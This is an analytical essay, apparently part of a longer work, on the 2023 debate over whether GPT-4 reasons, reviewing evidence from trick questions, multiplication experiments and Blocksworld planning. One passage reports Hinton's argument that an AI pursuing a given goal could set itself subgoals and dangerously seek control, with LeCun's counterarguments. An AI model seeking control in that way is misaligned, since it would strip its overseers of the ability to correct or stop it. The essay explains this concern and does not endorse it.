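Hinton also had a general argument against people who called language models glorified autocomplete. He accepted that the models predict the next word, but told Pelley, "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." He says in a *New Yorker* profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), that training a system to predict very well forces it to understand.

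One of Hinton's examples was a joke. He had written "Fox News is an oxy moron" to someone at the network, and he asked ChatGPT to explain it. Its first explanation was that he was calling Fox News fake news. After he pointed out the space before "moron", it explained that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. According to Rothman, this astonished Hinton. It is impressive, though ChatGPT needed Hinton's hint to explain the second meaning.

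Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been arguing with Hinton for thirty years, rejected the general argument. His reply, *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, reprints the broadcast with his own objections inserted. He wrote that a program with enough text can predict fairly well by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. He added that he could do the same with Ancient Greek without understanding it.

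The best answer to this is that there are too many possible sentences to look up. If a writer has ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-word sentences. A collection of ten trillion words contains at most about 10¹³ of them, or one in ten million. A model that continues new sentences well must therefore have learned something more general than the sentences in its collection. Marcus admits that language models do more than look things up. But a model could do more than copy and still not understand, by learning partial regularities such as which words go together or how a piece of advice usually ends.

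*I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) describes something like this in the thinking of its author, a statistician, who sometimes tries to "autocomplete" an answer. He doesn't do this automatically, the way he might drive a familiar route to work, but he describes it as shallow thinking, closer to matching patterns than to logic. If people can produce plausible sentences this way, a plausible sentence is weak evidence of deeper thinking.

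A model can be excellent at prediction overall and still reason badly, because developers score it in training on its average error across all the words in a text. The error on each word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose one word in a hundred can be predicted only by working something out, and a model that can't do so gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10. Its error on those words is 3.3 bits, which adds 0.033 bits per word to its average. If one word in five is a toss-up between two equally good choices, such as "big" and "large", the toss-ups add 0.2 bits per word to every model's average, about six times as much.

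But training does reward the model for removing that last 0.033 bits. Once a large model has learned grammar, style and common facts, predicting words that depend on reasoning accounts for more of the error it can still reduce. Hinton's argument is a good reason to expect some reasoning to develop, but it doesn't establish how much GPT-4 had acquired by 2023, which is what he and his critics disagreed about.

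### Marcus on reliability

Marcus gave more weight to the silly mistakes that the models kept making. One had recently claimed that Liz Cheney became Speaker of the House in a 220–215 vote that never took place. Others claimed that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks, or learned that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son but couldn't infer that she is his mother. For Marcus, intelligence means reasoning flexibly and *reliably* about unfamiliar things, so he saw GPT-4's performance as "a kind of unreliable mimicry". He also accused Hinton and Pelley of confirmation bias because they showed viewers a success and none of the known failures.

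The charge of confirmation bias against Hinton's demonstration is right. The models' errors do less damage to his position. They show that the models reasoned less well than people, as Hinton had said. They would refute his claim of "simple reasoning" only if reasoning had to be reliable, and few people would apply that rule to the students who said the ball cost 10 cents.

The errors also point to different problems. The mistake about feathers and bricks looks like a failure to check a familiar answer, since both weigh a pound in the well-known version of the riddle. The invented vote is a false statement of fact. The failure about Cruise's mother might come from how a model stores and retrieves facts. Similarly, most people who know the alphabet find it easier to say which letter follows Q than which precedes it. To test inference alone, one would put the sentence about Cruise in the prompt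 and then ask who his mother was.

Hinton had his own explanation for invented facts, which he preferred to call confabulation. He told Rothman about John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, who described conversations about Watergate before he knew that tapes of them existed. Dean got details wrong and mixed up who had said what, but he had the gist right. Hinton thought human memory normally works this way, with people reconstructing events rather than replaying them. The comparison explains why a system that understands might still make things up, but it doesn't cover a vote that never happened, where the gist is also false.

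Marcus also objected to the five-year forecast. In 2016 Hinton had said it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists", and seven years later machines had replaced none of them. This is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's predicted dates, but a weaker reason to distrust his view of what systems can do. A hospital may keep its radiologists even when software reads scans well, because they do other work, and Marcus thought the best results came from combining radiologists with software.

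### Analogy machines

Hinton thought people overestimated the role of explicit reasoning in their own thinking. He told Rothman that people are "analogy machines, with a little bit of reasoning built on top". In his view, they use that reasoning to notice when an analogy has given the wrong answer and correct it.

Hinton was arguing against symbolic AI. With symbols, a computer can determine only whether two things are the same or different. A neural network represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that captures many features of what the word refers to. Things that are alike in some respect have partly similar vectors, which makes analogies easy. His example for On the Media was a request for ChatGPT to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT wrote that socks were "endowed with certain inalienable rights by their manufacturer".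 It had replaced the Declaration's Creator with a manufacturer, which is to a sock what a creator is to a person, and no rule about socks would have produced that analogy.

In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from late 2023, Hinton said that expertise works similarly. Beginners reason their way through a case, while an experienced doctor often looks at a patient and knows what is wrong. If the diagnosis is wrong, a good doctor revises the intuition. Writers don't know why the next word comes to mind either, and Hinton thought the choice drew on more or less everything they had ever learned.

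If Hinton was right, the lack of a full System 2 mattered less than Bengio supposed. GPT-4 would already have System 1, the larger part of human intelligence, and a weak version of System 2. Hinton's theory fits well with Frankish's proposal that System 1 generates System 2 thinking, and with the account of mental arithmetic as a string of intuitive steps.

But reasoning can be essential even when it plays a small part. A person needs the "little bit of reasoning" to avoid the wrong answer in the bat-and-ball problem, and a long proof needs it at every line. Hinton also cited chess, saying that programmers had to supply intuition before computers could play well. The strongest chess programs also kept their search through possible moves, so chess is as good an example for Bengio as for Hinton. The beginner in Hinton's medical example reasons first, so the example doesn't show how someone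 with only intuition would handle a disease that nobody had seen before.

Bengio told Rothman that much of the work on neural networks had been about "solving the 'intuition' aspect of the mind". He didn't dispute the importance of intuition and agreed with Hinton about what neural networks were good at, but the two differed over how much was left to do.

### Sally's sisters

In 2025 Hinton gave GPT-4 another riddle in a CBS interview. Sally has three brothers, and each brother has two sisters. How many sisters does Sally have? Business Today (2025) reported that GPT-4 answered two. The correct answer is one, because the brothers' two sisters are Sally and one other girl. "It surprises me it still screws up on that," Hinton said. He also admitted that he tended to believe GPT-4 even though he should probably be suspicious.

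This riddle has a tempting wrong answer, two, because the question already attaches that number to the word "sisters", much as $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents. To avoid it, the solver has to switch from a brother's point of view to Sally's and leave her out of the count. The house-painting riddle has no equally tempting wrong number. GPT-4 solved that riddle but failed this one, as one would expect from a system with good intuitions and weak checking, which is how Bengio described the models and roughly how Hinton described people.

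People make mistakes on the same riddle. Business Today gives the correct answer as "one, Sally herself". The number is right, but Sally's sister is the other girl. A test that checked only the number would mark this answer as correct.

Hinton's surprise suggests that he had expected more of GPT-4 than his cautious words in 2023 implied. But a single failure, like a single success, doesn't show how often a model reasons well. GPT-4 was also two years old by then, so its failure is weak evidence about AI in 2025. Users who tried the riddle on newer models said the models solved it. These reports are anecdotal, and the models' training data might have included similar puzzles, which are common online.

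### Known ingredients and missing ones

The two men differed more clearly over what it would take to make the models better. Bengio had told the Senate that he and LeCun believed researchers still had to discover some of the necessary ingredients, while Hinton thought they probably already knew them all. If Hinton was right, developers needed only more computing power, more data and better use of existing methods.

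This is harder to test than it looks, because nobody defined "ingredient". If developers used reinforcement learning, which is decades old, to train a language model to reason well, Hinton could say that they had only combined known parts, while Bengio could say that the new training objective was the missing ingredient. He had suggested in June that developers might keep their architectures and change how they trained them.

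LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed that the models lacked something important, but like Bengio he varied between saying that they could not reason and saying that they reasoned poorly. In September 2023 he told a Senate committee that language models had "limited abilities to reason" and that even the best AI was far from human intelligence (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He was blunter in an interview with TIME that year, *Yann LeCun*, where he said that making the models bigger would not lead to human intelligence and called them an "off-ramp" from the road towards it. In January 2024 he told TIME that they "can't really reason". By March, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he allowed that they might reason and plan in a very primitive way.

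He thought the models lacked part of System 1 as well as the deliberate reasoning Bengio found missing. Bengio's testimony credits him with the belief that researchers had mostly worked out intuitive intelligence, but he told Rothman that physical intuition would be "the big challenge of the next decade". Any cat can jump its way to the top of a shelf, he said, and no AI system came close to that kind of ability except self-driving cars. Those took hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training, while any teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours.

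In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). Fast Company Middle East also reported that he dismissed the "doomer" view and had a low opinion of the models' grasp of the world.

LeCun partly explained his disagreement with Hinton by his view that the models were weak. But that view may not fully explain why he was calm, because Bengio shared much of it and was alarmed. According to Bengio, LeCun also shared his estimate of when human-level AI might arrive. If that is accurate, the two men differed mainly about what would happen once such systems existed.

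LeCun gave TIME two reasons for optimism. He said engineers could build systems with objectives they could not violate, much as engineers had made jet airliners safe over decades of careful work. He also said intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, citing orangutans, which are clever but not social and have no wish to rule anyone. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died while the aviation industry was learning from its mistakes.

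Hinton told WNYC Studios that an effective AI system will set itself smaller goals on the way to the one people gave it, just as someone who wants to fly home has to get to an airport first. Gaining more control helps with almost any goal, so in his argument a system could dangerously seek control without any desire to dominate for its own sake. LeCun's orangutan example doesn't address this argument, although his built-in objectives might if anyone could make them work. Whether they would work doesn't depend on whether GPT-4 reasoned, and someone who agrees with Bengio about System 2 could take either side on the risk.

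### What each view predicts

Neither Hinton nor Bengio wrote down predictions for particular experiments, but their positions imply some. Both expected the models to make mistakes, so trick questions and long calculations do little to distinguish their views, though critics such as Marcus relied heavily on trick questions. Disguised tasks, which keep the logic of a familiar problem but change its names or setting, are more useful. People also do worse when the content changes, as with the argument about cigarettes and millionaires, so how much a model's performance drops matters more than whether it drops.

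Finding that a language model represents a situation internally also wouldn't show whether Hinton or Bengio was right, because Bengio too thought that language models had a world model of sorts, mixed up with the machinery that produced their answers. Their views differ on how good that world model was and whether a language model could use it in unfamiliar cases.

| Test | If Bengio was right | If Hinton was right | Same prediction? |
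|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | Many errors, because the model seldom checks the first answer that fits | Many errors, often like the ones people make | **Same** |
| Long calculations | Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows | Accuracy falls as the number of steps grows | **Same** |
| Disguised tasks | A large drop, well beyond what people show | A smaller drop, closer to what people show | Different |
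| Internal representations | Present but patchy, and a poor guide in unfamiliar cases | Good enough to guide answers in unfamiliar cases | Different |
| Added thinking steps | Some improvement, then a limit until researchers find a missing piece | Improvement that continues with more training and known methods | **Same** for early gains, different later |

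## Trick questions and long calculations

Hinton and Bengio both gave reasons to expect GPT-4 to make many mistakes on trick questions and long calculations. It failed at long calculations, but it did much better than people on one famous type of trick question.

### Potatoes, jackets and bats

The bat-and-ball problem is widely available online, so a model may have memorized its answer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tried to avoid this in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* by testing ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on 150 new problems modelled on the three in Frederick's test. A program generated 100 of the problems, and research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the other 50.

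Fifty of the problems were about prices. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but 40 cents comes to mind first. Another fifty were about rates of work. If 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets? Each person needs 7 hours per jacket, so the answer is 7 hours, though the pattern suggests 4. The last fifty were about doubling. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full on day 59, though many people say day 30.

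The researchers also recruited 500 people online and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Wrote out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | Almost never |
| GPT-3 (its "davinci-003" version) | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 97% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 85% |

Smaller and older models mostly gave wrong answers of no particular kind. GPT-1 answered the question about the bats with "a lot". Two of the smaller GPT-3 models got 15% right, but nearly all their correct answers were to the problems about rates of work, where repeating the most common number in the question happens to give the right answer. The tempting mistakes rose from under 5% of answers in the small models to between 70% and 90% in the largest versions of GPT-3, because a model has to understand a trick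 question fairly well to make them.

The instruction to use algebra, which raised GPT-3's score to 28%, made it write out steps every time and cut its tempting wrong answers from 80% to 29%. But other wrong answers nearly tripled, from 15% to 43%, because much of the algebra was bad. Writing out steps made GPT-3 less likely to give the first answer that fitted, but deliberation also needs a sound method, which the steps often didn't supply.

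The researchers also told the two ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. GPT-3.5 did about as well as before. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 88%, and the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong rose from zero to 10%. Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 a little, but it could solve most of the problems without them.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT models had well-developed intuitions. They call the short answers intuitive because they think a model can't deliberate without writing out steps. They infer this from how the models work, and the answers themselves don't establish it. To find the price of the camera, a model has to subtract 1 from 1.40 and halve the result, and a network with dozens of layers may well be able to do both operations in one pass. That could be described as either good intuition or quick calculation.

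### New wording and familiar methods

A newly worded problem can still need no new reasoning, since each of the three kinds has a formula. For the price problems, the answer is the total minus the difference, divided by two. For work problems like the one about jackets, it is the number of hours already given. For doubling problems like the one about bats, it is one day less than the time given. Hagendorff and colleagues put solved examples before each question and showed how quickly a model can pick up such formulas. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the work problems after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems after seven, and from 0% to 78% on the price problems after thirty.

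If GPT-3 could learn that much from a few examples in a prompt, GPT-4 could have learned it from the many puzzles in its training text. The researchers think the ChatGPT models had probably seen enough similar problems to answer intuitively, and list this as a limitation of the study. Writing new questions kept the models from recalling the exact answers, but they could still have recalled the method.

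The other test in Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski's preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) is harder to explain this way, because every question depended on a different fact and no single formula would have helped. Each of the 50 questions hid a false assumption. One asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid", though the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers asked it separately where the church was, and counted the answer as a lapse of attention only if the model knew. GPT-3 spotted 18% of the false assumptions, GPT-3.5 74%, GPT-4 88% and people 26%.

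Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have done better than GPT-3 because OpenAI used human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI published too little for outsiders to check this. Size probably doesn't explain the improvement, since OpenAI made GPT-3.5 by further training the same GPT-3 model that did so badly, and the two are likely about equally large. If Hagendorff and colleagues are right, a change in training removed much of a weakness that had looked like a missing piece of System 2, and either Hinton or Bengio could have cited that as support for his view.

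In his interview with Reese, Kosinski asked why people insist that a human who does something understands it but look for another explanation when a model does the same. A fair answer is that, unlike most people, a model may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles. One way to allow for this is to change the problems so that the formula gives the wrong answer. For example, if the bats fill the cave on day 60, it was a quarter full on day 58, two doublings earlier, but a model that had only learned to subtract one day would answer 59.

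In 2025, GPT-4 miscounted Sally's sisters in a riddle that also has a tempting wrong answer but isn't of any kind that Hagendorff and colleagues tested. This is another reason for caution about the 96% score, which measures performance on three families of problems and is weaker evidence about trick questions in general.

*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, a later study of several models, found that most of their wrong answers were not the ones that human biases produce. GPT-3.5 showed human biases more often than any other model tested, but in only 21.7% of cases. This is evidence against the idea that language models reason like people, only somewhat worse. GPT-3's mistakes about potatoes and bats looked human partly because each question was designed to tempt people into one particular mistake.

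### Multiplying longer numbers

Multiplication is a better test of long reasoning because anyone can make up a problem that no one has written down before. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and the method for multiplying them is the one children learn for smaller numbers. Liu and Low tested GPT-4 on numbers of up to five digits in *Goat* (May 2023). *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) did the same with 100 problems of each size.

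| Digits in each number | Correct answers, Liu and Low | Correct digits, Liu and Low | Correct answers, *Dissecting Multiplication* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 97% |
| 3 | 30.3% | 83.0% | 60% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 61.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0% | 47.9% | 0% |

The two studies got different results for three-digit numbers, perhaps because they used different prompts or versions of GPT-4, but both found the same collapse. GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how the problem was written. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), it got 46% of three-digit problems right when the numbers were in digits, but only 17% when they were spelled out in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) found that for some lengths its accuracy depended on which of the two numbers came first, although the product is the same either way. Neither change would have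 affected a system that read the numbers correctly and reliably applied the rules of multiplication.

Some of these failures come from the way the software splits numbers into tokens for the model. GPT-4 receives 74,815 as "748" and "15", and 7,481 as "748" and "1". The token "748" therefore stands for 748 hundreds in the first number and 748 tens in the second, so the columns don't line up. Liu and Low think this may be why GPT-4 added two 16-digit numbers correctly 94.1% of the time, but only 9.4% of the time when one number had 16 digits and the other had 8, even though the second sum is easier on paper.

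Their results fit a claim in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Microsoft researchers on an early version of GPT-4. According to Liu and Low, the report said that GPT-4 had a short working memory and did poorly on arithmetic that combines several operations. People also have a short working memory, and most couldn't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, so a fairer comparison would give GPT-4 the equivalent of pencil and paper.

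Liu and Low added "Solve it step by step" to each problem, and GPT-4 improved only marginally. It put digits in the wrong columns, copied numbers incorrectly and miscalculated some partial products. Occasionally it gave the right final answer after wrong steps, so the answer can't have come from those steps alone.

GPT-4 did better when the prompt included examples of another method. Instead of ordinary long multiplication, the researchers split the smaller number by place value:

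397 × 4,429 = 4,429 × 300 + 4,429 × 90 + 4,429 × 7 = 1,328,700 + 398,610 + 31,003 = 1,758,313.

They then trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion adjustable numbers, on about a million arithmetic problems, with the multiplications worked out this way. It got 96.7% of the five-digit products right. Its software also splits every number into single digits, which Liu and Low consider the main reason for its success. So not all language models shared the inability to multiply, and much depended on how a model read numbers and which steps it had learned to write. But the small model had only learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and its accuracy gradually declined on longer ones.

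### Long multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied how models got such problems right. They broke each problem into a computation graph, a diagram in which each point is a number and arrows lead to it from the numbers used to calculate it.

The graph for 7 × 49 starts with the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which provides the last digit of the answer, 3, and a carry of 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28. Adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The longest path through this version of the graph has four steps: multiplying 7 by 9, taking the carry, adding it to 28, and joining the results. Dziri and colleagues call this length the depth, and it measures how many steps must be done one after another. They also measured width, which is roughly how many numbers the solver has to keep track of at once.

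They also used a logic puzzle, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives in each house, which car they have and which sport they like best. Another task was to pick numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum without picking two adjacent numbers. In the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. A solver can work backwards through the list, comparing at each number the best total that includes it with the best total that leaves it out.

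On all three tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4 and the other models fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. On three-digit multiplication, GPT-4 got 59% right and ChatGPT 55%. GPT-4 scored higher on most problem sizes when it was shown examples with the steps written out, but its accuracy still fell towards zero as the problems grew.

Dziri and colleagues tested whether the models just needed more training. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly every pair of numbers up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but did very badly on larger ones. They then trained it on problems with every step of long multiplication written out, up to three digits by two. Again it was almost perfect within that range and failed beyond it. Some networks suddenly learn a general rule if training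 continues long after they have mastered the examples. The researchers therefore kept training GPT-3, at a cost of $50,000 for the plain answers and $40,000 for the written steps, but it got no better at larger problems.

This result supports Bengio more than any other multiplication result from 2023, because it clearly shows the trouble with unfamiliar problems that he had described in 2019. GPT-3 had seen the whole procedure repeatedly and still didn't extend it by one digit. A child who has properly learned to multiply 352 by 46 may make a mistake on 3,527 by 46, but knows how to start and will usually get the right answer.

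But it has weaknesses as evidence about GPT-4. The researchers could not train GPT-4, and they acknowledge that their budget was limited and that other ways of writing the steps might work better. They did train a smaller network, GPT-2 XL, with one token per digit to check whether awkward tokens were to blame, and it still failed at three-digit problems.

### Matching familiar pieces

Dziri and colleagues think the models mostly matched parts of a problem to similar parts of problems they had seen. Some of their evidence is that GPT-4 nearly always got four-digit products wrong but almost always got the first two and last two digits right, according to *Can We Count on LLMs?*

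These are the digits one can get without doing the whole calculation. The product of 4,382 and 7,619 is 33,386,458. It must end in 8, because 2 × 9 = 18, and it must begin with about 33, because 4.4 × 7.6 is about 33. The digits in the middle depend on nearly everything. To measure how much a few digits of the question reveal about a digit of the answer, the researchers used

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

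where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer's digit *Y* beforehand and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the digits *X* of the question. The result is 1 if those digits settle the matter and 0 if they don't help at all. For the last digit of a product, given the last digits of the two numbers, it is exactly 1. For the first digit, given the two first digits, it is about 0.79. For the second-to-last digit, given the two last digits, it is only about 0.1. The models did well where the formula predicted an easy shortcut.

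This shows that the models used shortcuts, but a person who estimates a product does the same and may also know how to calculate it exactly. For their second piece of evidence, the researchers counted how often the sub-calculation behind each intermediate result in GPT-3's written solutions had appeared in its training examples. Sub-calculations from the training examples were much more common in solutions with correct final answers than in those with wrong ones.

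One would expect this correlation from a model that pieces together remembered fragments, but also, roughly, from a learner with a real but shaky method, since people too are better at the multiplication tables they have practised most. Common sub-calculations may also be easier in themselves, for example because they involve zeros. The correlation alone therefore can't establish whether the model is recalling fragments or using a method, although it fits well with GPT-3's failure on larger problems.

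Their third piece of evidence is that GPT-3, trained with written steps only on multiplications of up to three digits by two, sometimes got four digits by two right. In 82.3% of those correct answers, at least one of the written steps was wrong. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had memorised the answers instead of working them out, because finished multiplications are common in training text and the intermediate steps are rare.

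### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues examined how often early mistakes spoiled later steps. They compared how often the models calculated a step incorrectly with how often they calculated it correctly from a number that was already wrong. The second kind of error was usually more common. The models could do single steps well enough, but they got few long calculations right.

LeCun has used a simple version of this point against language models in general. If a model can make a mistake at every step and can't correct it later, its chance of reaching a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 95% of the time.

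The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to an accountant working by hand. How many steps a solver can complete depends on its error rate. A solver that gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of completing about 34 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing almost 700. So the argument doesn't show that language models must fail at any particular length, and better training can let them complete much longer calculations.

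It also assumes that the solver never recovers. Dziri and colleagues allow for recovery in their own proof. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at a step, *c* the chance of getting back on track after a mistake, and *sₙ* the chance of being right after *n* steps. If both chances stay the same throughout, then

*sₙ* = (1 − ε − *c*) *sₙ₋₁* + *c*,

and in the long run *sₙ* settles at *c* / (*c* + ε). They argue that *c* is tiny, since in their set-up a model recovers only if it happens to reach the right number from a wrong one. In that case the long-run chance of success is close to zero.

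But someone who rereads their work can notice and fix mistakes. Suppose a model still goes wrong 2% of the time at each step, but also has a 10% chance at each step of catching and repairing an existing mistake. After 50 steps, it is right about 83% of the time instead of 36%. After 500 steps, it is still right about 83% of the time instead of almost never. Even poor proofreading greatly improves accuracy, as long as the model keeps doing it and doesn't introduce many new mistakes in the process.

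The reply is sound in principle, but in 2023 the models seldom corrected their mistakes unprompted. If they had, errors carried over from earlier steps would have been rarer in their solutions. Dziri and colleagues recommended adding planning and ways to refine answers, and other researchers were already building search and checking around the models.

Compounding errors also don't fully explain GPT-4's collapse at multiplication. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, GPT-4 got 60% of the three-digit problems right. With a constant error rate, that means getting each product right about 94.5% of the time, which predicts about 40% on the four-digit problems. GPT-4 got 6%. On two-digit problems it got 97%, when the same rate predicts 80%. Counting the additions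 wouldn't change these estimates much, because their number grows at a similar pace. Such a sharp drop looks more like a limit on how much GPT-4 could work out before answering.

### What one pass can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, analyses that limit mathematically for transformers, the networks built around the attention mechanism. GPT-4 and nearly all other large language models are transformers. The paper examines what a transformer can compute in a single pass if its internal numbers have limited precision. Because it has a fixed number of layers, a transformer can do a great many calculations in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence. If a task needs more sequential steps as the question gets longer, some questions will be too long for the network, however its adjustable numbers are set. For many such tasks, the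 proof depends on an unproved conjecture that most specialists believe.

A version of the shell game is a good example. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the third, and someone reads out a list of swaps: third and fifth, first and second, second and fifth. The ball moves to fifth place, stays there during the second swap, and then moves to second place. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes fewer stages than following them one by one, but a longer list still takes more stages. If the conjecture is right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow lists of every length in one pass.

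The game becomes easy if the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, because it then needs to look only at the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a more general result about such written steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, a transformer can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve under the same kind of limit on its own steps. This covers almost everything people normally use computers to calculate.

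Neither theorem does much to explain GPT-4's trouble with five-digit numbers. The limit on a single pass concerns questions of unlimited length. Pairing the swaps takes only ten rounds for a list of a thousand, and GPT-3's 96 layers ought to be plenty for that. Dziri and colleagues also point out that all their tasks, including multiplication, are of a kind that transformers can express. The theorem about written steps establishes only that suitable settings of the network's numbers exist. Training may never find them, as GPT-3's failure to extend long multiplication shows.

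An experiment on much smaller models shows the difference between what a network can do and what it learns to do. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Medium, an old 24-layer model, to multiply five-digit numbers. It was right 2% of the time when it had to give the answer at once, and 100% of the time when it learned to write out the partial products first, with their digits reversed so that each carry came before the digit that needed it.

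They then trained a network to predict the step-writing model's internal states, and a second one to produce the answer directly from those predictions. This system wrote no steps and got 96% right. A version with 12 layers instead of 24 got 97% right on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones, so depth seems to matter. But the 24-layer networks could evidently do most of the calculation internally, and ordinary training on questions and answers hadn't taught them how. All of these tests used numbers of the same length as the training problems, so they don't show that any of the models had learned to multiply numbers of any length.

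Deng and colleagues compare their method to the way people turn deliberate reasoning into intuition through practice. In that sense, the line between System 1 and System 2 in a language model depends partly on training, since the model can do the same calculation in writing or inside its layers.

Language models can immediately answer only slightly harder problems than they could in 2023. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right without writing any steps, while GPT-4 got between 30% and 60%. Even the most advanced models still can't do five-digit multiplication without writing steps. A current model that reliably gets five-digit products right must therefore be writing out steps or using a calculator.

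## Stacking blocks and solving familiar tasks in disguise

The hard part of a planning problem is deciding what to do next, whereas long multiplication follows a fixed method that settles each step. Researchers can also disguise a planning problem by changing every name in it while keeping the logic the same. The resulting drop in a model's score is one of the few results from 2023 about which Bengio's and Hinton's views lead to different expectations.

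### Three blocks and a hand

Blocksworld is a planning problem with a long history in AI research. It consists of a table, some coloured blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it is holding, unstack a block from another block, or stack the block it is holding on another. A block with nothing on top of it is called clear. The hand can take only clear blocks, and it can stack a block only on a clear one.

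Suppose the red block is on the blue one and the orange block stands alone. The goal is a tower with blue on orange and orange on red. Once the red block is out of the way, it is tempting to put blue straight onto orange. That achieves half the goal, but it traps orange under blue, and orange still has to go onto red. A valid plan builds from the bottom:

1. Unstack red from blue.
2. Put down red.
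3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.
5. Pick up blue.
6. Stack blue on orange.

A program can check this plan without any judgement. It keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. Each move has preconditions, which must be on the list before the hand can make the move, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Picking up orange requires that orange is clear, that it is on the table and that the hand is empty. The program then deletes those three facts and adds "the hand is holding orange". If *s* is the list and *a* is the move, then

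new *s* = (*s* − deleted(*a*)) ∪ added(*a*), provided that *s* contains every precondition of *a*.

The plan is valid as long as every step's preconditions are met and the goal is on the final list, even if a shorter plan exists.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used programs of this kind to write problems and mark the answers. Its roughly 26,250 prompts test eight abilities, including making a plan, checking someone else's plan and replanning after an unexpected change. Most earlier claims that language models could plan were based on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell whether the model worked out a plan or retrieved one.

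### GPT-4's plans

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University published the main results for GPT-4. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave it 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The prompt explained the rules in English. GPT-4 solved 210 problems, or 35%. It did no better when the prompt included a solved example, and hardly any better when the example also listed every true fact before and after each move. GPT-3.5 solved at most 37. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on 1,000 other solved problems, it solved 122.

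GPT-4 often broke the rules, for example by moving a block that had another on top of it. The researchers then rechecked its plans with a program that ignored all preconditions and never deleted a fact, so the hand could pull a block from the bottom of a tower and nothing it achieved could be undone. Even under these looser rules, about 39% of the plans didn't reach the goal.

People did much better than GPT-4. Of 50 participants who each got one of the 600 problems, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. Even allowing for the small sample, people's true success rate is very unlikely to be as low as GPT-4's.

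### The same problems under other names

In 1998 Drew McDermott introduced problems with disguised names into a planning competition to test whether the competing programs could handle any problem or only the ones their programmers had in mind. Valmeekam and colleagues later gave GPT-4 problems disguised in the same way.

In the first disguise, picking up became "attack", putting down became "succumb", unstacking became "feast" and stacking became "overcome". A clear block had "province", a block on the table had "planet", and an empty hand was "harmony". Letters replaced the colours, so if red is *a*, blue is *b* and orange is *c*, the plan above becomes: feast *a* from *b*, succumb *a*, attack *c*, overcome *c* from *a*, attack *b*, overcome *b* from *c*. The second disguise used random strings such as "1jpkithdyjmlikck".

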